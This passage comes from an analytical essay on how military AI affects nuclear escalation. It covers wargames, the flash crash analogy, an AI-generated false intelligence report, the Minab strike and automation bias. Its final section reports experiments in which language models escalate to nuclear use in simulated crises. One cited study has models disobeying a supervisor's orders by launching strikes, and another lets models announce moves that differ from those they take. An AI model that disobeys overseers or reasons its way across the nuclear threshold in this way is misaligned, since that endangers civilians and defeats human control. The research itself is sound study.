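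Speed alone does not make the exchange grow. If one side's system answers with *a* times the force it has just received, and the other's with *b* times, each pair of moves multiplies the force by *ab*. The fighting dies away if *ab* is less than 1 and grows if it is more. If the first side's system is programmed for restraint and answers with 10 per cent less force than it received, while the second answers with 20 per cent more, *ab* is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and each round is 8 per cent heavier than the last.

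If two governments traded one round a day under these rules, the violence would double in nine days, and they could change the rules on any of those days. The machines complete a round in four seconds, so the violence doubles in 36 seconds.

The first side's engineers could not have discovered this by testing, because they knew only *a*. Scharre makes the same point about real systems, which an armed force can test thoroughly without knowing how they will interact with the enemy's.

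Physical weapons would not sustain this pace for long, because ships run out of missiles and drones have to refuel and rearm. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarises his view that logistics limit physical warfare but not cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. An exchange of 300 moves is therefore easier to imagine between computer networks than between fleets.

A more important limit of the example is that systems without nuclear weapons cannot cross the nuclear threshold, however fast they are. After 300 moves, a person still has to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but in a situation he did not choose. He may have lost ships and crews, and some of his radars may have stopped working. Nobody can yet tell him who started the fighting, and his opponent is in the same position and may be about to act.

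### How leaders could inherit a nuclear crisis

Johnson's 2021 article explains how a conventional clash of this kind could become nuclear through inadvertent escalation, which happens when one side crosses a threshold that it considers harmless but the other considers significant. Johnson takes three causes of such escalation from the political scientist Barry Posen and argues that AI makes each one worse.

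One cause is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another. In peacetime, the resulting mutual suspicion builds over years. Johnson argues that during a war, machine speed would leave both sides fewer options and less time to reverse it. Another cause is the fog of war, the confusion created by incomplete and contradictory reports. Johnson thinks digital systems make it worse by giving commanders more information than they can absorb, some of it false, and less time to sort it.

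The remaining cause, offensive military doctrine, matters most for the nuclear threshold. Modern forces plan to attack radars, air defences and command posts early in a war, and several nuclear powers use the same equipment for their conventional and nuclear forces. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030 in which NATO sends autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, as part of a campaign to expel an invading army. NATO would see this as a conventional operation, but Moscow might see it as the first stage of an attempt to disable its nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them while it could.

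The danger would exist even if NATO attacked the same radars with piloted aircraft. Speed adds to it because the damage could be complete before Moscow asked what the attack was for or NATO explained it. Johnson writes that AI creates new rungs on the ladder and new shortcuts up and down it, so each side may misjudge which rung the other is on.

Johnson's argument is theoretical, and no war has yet escalated in this way. He doubts that AI alone would transform strategy, and expects it mainly to reinforce the effects of weapons that already threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. He also acknowledges that uncertainty about what an opponent's machines might do could make a government more careful.

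### The flash crash and the "flash war"

Financial markets have already produced a runaway exchange between machines. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes, then recovered most of it.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises what regulators found. A fund manager's program was selling E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. It was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then sold heavily. Their trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, with few other buyers, the high-frequency programs passed contracts back and forth to each other.

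At 2.45 pm the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, triggering a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange that automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not carry them out (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Once trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange.

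The five-second pause interrupted the loop between the fast programs and gave buyers time to return. It did not correct the program that had helped to start the fall. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that this program went on selling until 2.51, by then into a rising market.

Scharre uses the crash as his model for a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other so fast that the fighting escalates before people can control it. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the market's circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly. Johnson explains that this is because no authority above states can make them adopt a circuit breaker or obey it. The Chicago exchange, by contrast, could halt all trading in the contract without the traders' consent.

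The comparison also fails because two countries at war have a real dispute and, after the first exchange of fire, real losses that cannot be reversed, such as a sunk ship. In the Flash Crash, the companies in the index were worth about as much at three o'clock as at two, so buyers had good reason to return as soon as the programs stopped. Stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of that afternoon's trades. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news had caused the fall, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

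The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless sees circuit breakers as a promising safeguard for military AI. A state could install them in its own systems without anyone's permission. In the example of the 300 moves, a tripped breaker sets *a* to zero, which ends the exchange if the enemy's system only responds to attacks.

Laird warns that autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack during a lull, even if the other side meant it as a sign of restraint. A one-sided pause is therefore safe only against some opponents, and a government may not know which kind it faces. An agreed pause would be safer if each government could trust the other to keep it.

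### RAND's game with autonomous forces

The research organisation RAND ran a war game to find out whether decisions made at machine speed would cause escalation at machine speed. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview with Yuna Wong, who led the study, describes the scenario. China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons.

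An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the moves in the wargame. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. American and Japanese ships then exercised near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully automated, and China only watched.

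China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could see no purpose in it. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.

The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. Wong said it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued.

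RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It also found that players showed resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their weapons, and that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

Escalation also depended on whether humans or machines made the decisions and which of them were in danger. The United States and Japan relied mostly on human decisions and put machines in danger, while China relied more on machine decisions and had people in danger. RAND considered the American and Japanese arrangement safer because people could intervene and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. But it also left the United States and Japan reacting while China chose when to escalate.

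The game is weaker evidence about speed than RAND's conclusion suggests. In the published sequence, the American and Japanese side chose to take the first step that killed people, after China had shot down their aircraft. The one-ship blockade confused the Americans because they could not see the reason for it, and they would have been just as confused if it had taken a month. The moves illustrate poor attribution, and the temptation to treat attacks on uncrewed vehicles as low-stakes, at least as well as they illustrate a lack of time. It was also only one game, and other players might have stopped earlier.

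### Fast weapons and slow governments

One reply to the case against the ladder is that only some decisions have to be fast. A ship's defences must react in seconds, but the decision to widen a war belongs to different people, who need not decide as quickly. The Pentagon's priorities, as Scharre and Depp describe them, are consistent with this reply, since the United States is speeding up its battlefield decisions well ahead of its nuclear ones.

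In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz gives a reason to expect this to last. He argues that many warnings about AI depend on leaders acting against their own strong interest in keeping control over escalation. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, especially when those weapons can destroy cities. Johnson fears that leaders will hand too much to machines, but he acknowledges in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that nuclear-armed states generally agree not to delegate decisions that directly affect nuclear command.

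Horowitz adds that nuclear powers already plan for defeat in a conventional war, and sometimes for a quick defeat. A country that loses its army in two days instead of two months still has its nuclear weapons, and its enemy still has reason to fear them.

Many autonomous systems will also be slower than the 300-move example suggests. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation separates systems that must act at machine speed, such as cyber defences and missile interceptors, from those that leave time for a person to take part, such as loitering weapons, decoys and supply vehicles. It expects the slower systems to be the most common on future battlefields and usually less likely to cause escalation.

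Scharre thinks human control is particularly important for managing escalation, because people can follow vague instructions. A commander can tell a captain to defend his ship but not start a war, and trust him to work out what that means in the moment. Scharre is unsure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. Experiments can test how language models behave in a simulated crisis, but even a model that understood the instruction perfectly would face an enemy's system that might not.

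The weak point in this reply is that a fast conventional battle can also rush nuclear decisions. A government can decide slowly only if it loses little by waiting. A country with missile submarines at sea can let a conventional battle run for hours without risking its ability to retaliate. A country whose launchers and command posts are within reach of enemy drones may feel that the battle is forcing its nuclear decision.

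Horowitz accepts that fear of fast conventional defeat could push states towards launch on warning or giving commanders advance authority to fire. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as vulnerable states that might turn to automation. The claim that political decisions can stay slow is fairly convincing for the United States, but much less so for the governments that would have most to fear from the speed of American forces.

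### Whether AI can buy time

AI could also give leaders more time to think during a missile's flight, by recognising the launch sooner or checking the warning faster. Horowitz argues that this could ease the pressure to react to a false warning. He relies on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgements and slower, deliberate ones. People under time pressure tend to fall back on the quick kind.

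The benefit of a faster warning depends on the flight time. The table compares a warning that takes four minutes to arrive, the slowest that the Soviet lecturers of the 1970s expected, with a hypothetical one that takes one minute. It leaves out the time needed to send and carry out an order.

| Missile | Flight time | Left after a 4-minute warning | Left after a 1-minute warning |
|---|---|---|---|
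| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 26 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Pershing II, usual estimate | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Pershing II, Danilevich's figure | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

Saving three minutes hardly matters for an intercontinental missile, but for the Pershing II it would give leaders five minutes to decide instead of two, on Danilevich's figure. Five minutes is still far less than the week Kennedy took to make a decision of this kind.

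A few minutes are useful if someone can check the warning against independent evidence. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. He also thought that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction. He was right, though he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

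Software might speed up the first kind of check. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program that judges whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, so that operators see fewer false tracks. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of past ones, or spot a failing sensor. Agahi is less confident about Petrov's second kind of check, because deciding whether a launch is a real threat takes political knowledge that the system may lack. Training data is also a problem, according to Horowitz, because there have been almost no real nuclear attacks and engineers would have to use simulated ones.

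Operators also have to trust the software neither too much nor too little. Horowitz describes experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid had not flagged and followed its advice when other good evidence contradicted it. Officers who behaved like this would make less use of the extra minutes the software gave them. An officer who trusts a sound program too little also loses its benefit, because he ignores it when it classifies a warning as false. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be the greater danger while the technology is new.

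Commanders may use the time AI saves to act sooner rather than to think longer. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that AI could give commanders more time for informed decisions, but could also help them anticipate an enemy's nuclear strike and preempt it sooner. Agahi writes that AI greatly shortened the time the US military needed for targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. She cites a strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

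The argument that faster analysis buys time for decisions is good for early warning, because analyzing the data faster doesn't make the missile arrive sooner. The argument is weak for a battle between automated forces, where the deadline is the enemy's next move and an enemy with faster software will move sooner. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) warns that stability may depend on keeping warnings from coming faster than people can understand them, which is a reason to fund checking alarms as well as detecting launches.

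### Which parts of the ladder survive

Faster decisions do the most damage to the fine gradations among Kahn's conventional rungs. He expected governments to bargain by moving from one rung to another, but governments cannot do that while automated systems are passing through several rungs a minute. Planners could still use the rungs afterwards to describe how far a clash had escalated.

Faster decisions do less damage to thresholds, because a government can set them beforehand and build them into the machines, which then need no pause to observe them. A drone can follow the order that kept Indian pilots behind the Line of Control in 1999, and it will not cross for a better angle of attack, although it may misjudge its position. The most important rule of this kind is to keep nuclear weapons off autonomous systems, since otherwise the 300 moves could continue past the nuclear threshold. Russia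 has announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, Poseidon, though Horowitz notes disagreement over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

RAND's wargame suggests a new threshold between destroying machines and killing people. Both sides could see it, and they played differently once someone had crossed it. But the threshold is less secure than it looks, because a state may attack uncrewed vehicles expecting no consequences, then face an enemy that sends crews to stop it.

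Faster decisions make escalation dominance more dangerous. A state with faster forces might win the next rung before its opponent can respond, which resembles dominance as Kahn understood it. But the slower side would know this in advance, and its best chance might be to act first. In Jervis's terms, speed raises the chance for both countries that any given step leads to all-out war.

AI changes the timetable less above the nuclear threshold, where missile flight times already set it. Pauses at that level still depend on the communications that Ball thought would fail. After a clash between automated forces, leaders would need those communications before any nuclear weapon had exploded, because each government would have to reach its own machines to stop them.

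## Whether AI makes an opponent's moves easier or harder to read

To respond to an attack in proportion, leaders have to judge its size, its purpose and whether anyone ordered it. This was hard even without AI. In the Proud Prophet war game, two sides with a working hot line still misunderstood each other's signals. AI could give leaders a better picture of what an opponent is doing, but it could also produce false reports that look reliable. It also lets armed forces field weapons that attack without a human decision.

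### Telling a small attack from a large one

General Meyer doubted in 1973 that Soviet leaders would recognise an attack as limited if it involved more than a few missiles. Software that combines satellite and radar data could count the missiles sooner and estimate where each is heading. A government might then learn that six missiles were approaching two airfields, not just that an attack had begun.

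Better accuracy could change what the government does next. Suppose it believes beforehand that any attack has a 30 per cent chance of being small. If its warning system classifies attacks correctly 70 per cent of the time, the chance that an attack reported as small really is small is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5.

If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 0.89. A government that wanted to be 75 per cent sure before holding back would hold back only with the more accurate system. But even a perfect count would not reveal what the attacker planned to do afterwards.

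CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes the broader, optimistic argument that algorithms support deterrence to the extent that they reduce uncertainty about a rival. CSIS tested the effect of AI on crises in two tabletop exercises in 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players ran Green State, whose ally had a territorial dispute with Purple State, a nuclear power. Purple State followed a script and escalated in every round, ending with conventional attacks on Green State's early-warning radars and air bases. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups, only one of which knew how advanced Purple State's AI was.

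In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The evidence is weak because, with about 15 players in each group, the test would miss a difference as large as 50 per cent against 80 per cent more than half the time. The exercise also varied only what players knew about a rival's AI, and it did not include any misreadings by an AI.

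The players' discussions are more informative than their choices. Those who knew about Purple State's AI wanted to send more surveillance aircraft, but worried that an automated warning system would mistake this for deliberate escalation. CSIS thinks this mistake is unlikely, because wars are so rare that software trained on past events would treat extra surveillance as routine. This is plausible, but the same software might treat preparations for a real attack as routine. The players who did not know about Purple State's AI sought more diplomatic contact and thought both sides would be safer if each understood the other's systems.

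### Drones as low rungs

Uncrewed aircraft could make signalling easier by adding low rungs to the escalation ladder, where a state can destroy a machine without killing anyone. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, put national security professionals through crisis scenarios in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint, and he found support for this pattern in a survey experiment and in past shootdowns. Lin-Greenberg argues that leaders who have lost only equipment have less need to retaliate and are less angry.

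A real crisis between the United States and Iran followed this pattern in 2019. On 20 June, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said he had learned that the strikes might kill about 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had deliberately spared a nearby American patrol aircraft with about 35 people aboard. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and two days later the United States bombed the militia it blamed.

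Drones do not make a rivalry safer if they cause enough extra incidents to outweigh the lower risk of escalation from each one. States send drones where they would not risk a crew, and rivals are more willing to shoot at them. If one crewed aircraft were shot down every ten years, with a 20 per cent chance of escalation each time, the average risk would be 2 per cent a year. One drone shootdown a year, with a 3 per cent chance of escalation each time, would carry a higher risk of 3 per cent a year.

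The 2019 case was also a close call, since Trump had already approved the strikes. People on the ground were operating the drone, so the United States at least knew what it had sent the aircraft to do. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border, its owner might not understand why any better than its target did.

### Automated nuclear threats

Automation could also make threats easier to believe. Schlesinger worried in 1974 that an enemy might not believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. A government that irreversibly handed the response over to a machine could not change its mind about carrying out the threat.

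In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report a survey experiment on British members of Parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens NATO countries, including Britain, with nuclear attack if they come to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

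This is some evidence that automation makes a threat credible, but in the scenario automation helps an aggressor keep what it has seized. A defender could also automate its threats. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, want the United States to build its own Dead Hand to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz consider automated launch "incredibly dangerous" and present their result as a warning that states may be tempted to adopt it.

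The respondents also knew from the questionnaire's scenario that the threat was automated. A real government would have to find out whether the machine existed and whether Russian leaders had kept a way to switch it off. If they had, the threat would be no more credible than an ordinary one.

A threat also has to leave the target safer if it complies, and this requires a reliable machine. Let *c* be the chance of a nuclear strike if the target intervenes and *e* the chance that the machine fires by mistake even if it does not. With *W* for the target's losses in a nuclear war and *V* for what it loses by giving way, the target should back down if

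(*c* − *e*)*W* > *V*.

Suppose *W* is 100 and *V* is 15. A threat that leaves the decision to people might have a *c* of 0.05 and an *e* of zero, and the target would intervene. Automation might raise *c* to 0.5. If the machine had a 0.1 per cent chance of firing by mistake each day, *e* would reach about 0.09 over a 90-day crisis. The target would still back down, since 0.41 × 100 is well above 15, but both countries would have run a one-in-twelve risk of nuclear war even though nobody crossed the line. If the machine were so unreliable that *e* reached 0.4, backing down would add too little safety to be worthwhile, and the target would have no reason not to intervene.

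### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and military aircraft were in the air before officials discovered that the report was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

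The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which made them look like any other report. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) says the intelligence about the manifest had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. CNN's reporting left it unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government.

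Human scrutiny stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin. Officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had used AI and found the mistake about the cargo. Nobody has publicly explained what made them look again. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The whole account rests on sources CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the CNN article at length, so readers can see how many of them supported each claim.

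| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |

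According to Schuler, neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters answered CNN's requests for comment. Other outlets relied on CNN, so their stories are not independent confirmation, and some changed the details. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, for example, credits the analyst with discovering the problem, while CNN credited officials who examined the analyst's report.

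Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate this operation, the strike on a school in Minab and any similar failures the government had not disclosed. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the senators relied on press reports and that the material they released does not independently establish either failure.

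The remark about almost starting a war is one person's opinion, and an earlier case suggests that a boarding might have ended less badly. In 1993, American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The United States followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients aboard. China was furious, but there was no fighting. In 2026, however, American forces were already at war in the region and preparing to board by force.

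The *Yinhe* affair also shows that false intelligence does not require AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier for them to be confident and much harder to see the data's origin. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed services had no common guidelines for catching them.

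### Maven and the school at Minab

The basic facts of the Minab strike are much better established. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that the United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility as of September.

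Old information was probably the main cause. In July, CNN reported that American personnel had ignored warnings about outdated entries in the targeting database, according to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece. The military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir command-and-control program that helps staff choose targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, one of about 1,000 targets American forces struck that day.

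The role of AI is less certain. Sources who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg blamed the school strike on flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

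If Petraeus is right, human control was in place but did not prevent the strike. Lack of time cannot fully explain it, because the school was a fixed site that planners could have checked before the war. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and started using more AI to verify intelligence, and Palantir has changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. These changes will help only if the checks use newer information than the original recommendation used.

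### Who trusts the machine too much

Keating calls the ship episode a textbook example of automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the study looked at how readily they changed their answers to follow the advice.

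People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their choices, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained officer would make the same mistake.

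The result is still worrying for the Pentagon's current policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. Many will soon have used AI enough to rely on it without knowing how it fails.

### What Petrov had that the analyst's readers lacked

People often cite Stanislav Petrov's decision to treat a missile warning as a malfunction in 1983 as an argument for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. But Petrov could overrule the computer only because he had several advantages. He could consult radar stations that did not depend on the satellites, and he knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that he thought his colleagues, professional soldiers who had learned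 to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

The separate source of evidence was probably the most important. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and that a program flags 99 per cent of those ships and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Most of the ships it flags will be innocent, because there are so many more of them. The chance that a flagged ship is carrying components is only

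(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.09.

If a separate check with the same accuracy also flags the ship, the chance rises from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. If the second check relies on the same data and repeats the same mistake, the chance stays at 9 per cent, although the commander now has two reports that agree.

The commanders who received the report on the Chinese ship would have had trouble noticing this, because the chatbot had merged public and secret information into one conclusion and the report's familiar format hid that AI had written it. A reviewer can overrule a machine only if they know that it was involved and which evidence it used.

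A reviewer also has to be free to disagree with a warning. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him afterwards, officially because he had not kept his log properly. An officer who expects punishment for overruling a correct warning, but not for passing on a false one, will usually pass the warning on.

Petrov also doubted the alarm because he thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. This reason is more troubling for supporters of limited war. By 1983 American policy had called for limited nuclear options for nine years, and a real limited strike might have looked much like his false alarm. An officer who dismisses warnings of small attacks as malfunctions will avoid acting on many false alarms, but he will also dismiss a real limited strike meant as a signal. If he takes every such warning seriously, a malfunction may set off the nuclear exchange that the limits were supposed to control.

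### Why an error looks like an order

If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would have had good reason to think Washington intended the boarding, because American commanders would have ordered it. Chinese leaders could not have known that the order was based on a chatbot's mistake.

An autonomous weapon might launch an attack that no one specifically ordered, but the victim's radar would show the same missile either way. The evidence that would distinguish an error from an order is in the owner's software, logs and orders. The owner would hesitate to share this evidence because an enemy could use it to learn how to defeat the weapon, and the victim would be reluctant to trust records that the owner could have altered.

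An apology does not solve the problem, because a government that ordered the attack could also blame a malfunction. Kahn allowed for this on rung 15 of his ladder, where an attacker tries to pass off a deliberate nuclear explosion as unintentional. Let *m* be the victim's estimate, before hearing any explanation, that the attack was an error. Suppose a government whose weapon malfunctioned always says so, and one that attacked on purpose makes the same claim with probability *g*. After hearing the claim, the victim should put the chance of an error at

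*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*g*).

If *m* is 0.2 and every deliberate attacker would claim a malfunction, the chance of an error is still 0.2 after the claim, so the victim learns nothing from it. The owner can provide better evidence of an error by doing something a deliberate attacker would rarely do, such as withdrawing every weapon of that type from the area. If only one deliberate attacker in ten would do that, the chance of an error rises to 0.71. But withdrawing weapons during a battle is dangerous, and a government that fears another attack may refuse.

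Governments misread each other's moves before weapons were autonomous. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Washington called the attack an accident, but Iranian leaders believed it was deliberate. Some historians think this belief helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later, because they feared the United States was entering the war. The misreading may have shortened that war, but a nuclear-armed government that thought a stronger enemy was joining the fight might have escalated instead.

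A government under attack would need to know the same day what happened, but even the weapon's owner may not know by then. Nearly eight months after the missiles hit the school in Minab, the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry had still not resolved what part AI played, according to EconoTimes.

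## How language models behave when given an escalation ladder

Unlike the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo, a model could have its facts right and still recommend a step that makes a war worse. Since 2024, researchers have tested for this by putting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into simulated crises and recording their choices. The models usually recognise the nuclear threshold, but whether they stay below it depends heavily on the experiment's rules and the goal the models are given.

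### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models run invented countries in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that those cases were rare and that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 newer models, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

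*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets, and they accepted more harm to civilians late in a crisis than at the start.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices changed readily with the framing of the scenario.

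### Payne's ladder

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, built a longer game around Kahn's ladder. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Payne replaced Kahn's 44 rungs with 30 options and gave each a score. The models saw only the descriptions.

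| Options | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender | 8 | −95 to −5 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 1 | 450 |
| Wider nuclear strikes (575 and 725), then threats of strategic attack (850 and 950) | 4 | 575 to 950 |
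| Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres | 1 | 1,000 |

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose the action it would take, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at once. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

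Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an option scored at 125 or more, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would raise that choice by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was accidental.

### Recognising the threshold and crossing it

All three models described the first use of a nuclear weapon as different in kind from conventional fighting. Yet in 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached a score of 450 or higher. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The count of 20 probably overstates deliberate nuclear use slightly, because it includes moves raised by accident and threats against cities, which score higher than a tactical strike.

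| Model | Games reaching 450 or more | Games reaching 850 or more | Games in which it chose all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 (accidents caused 2) | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini wrote in one game that crossing the nuclear threshold "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". Kahn thought that emotion as well as custom kept people from crossing it. Payne suggests that models may recognise the threshold without the fear that goes with it. He also points out that Cold War writing, which the models learned from, often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

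The models were more careful about all-out nuclear war. It happened in three games, and a model deliberately chose it in only one. Most of the simulated nuclear wars stayed short of total destruction, which supporters of limited nuclear options might find encouraging. But 86 per cent of the games ended because one side had gained a decisive lead, which left the loser no further chance to escalate.

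Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear moves. They de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes threats. The rate was lower after moves at 450 or above on the ladder, at 18 per cent in Payne's main text and 14 per cent in his appendix. Payne does not give the rate for conventional moves, which would make these figures easier to interpret.

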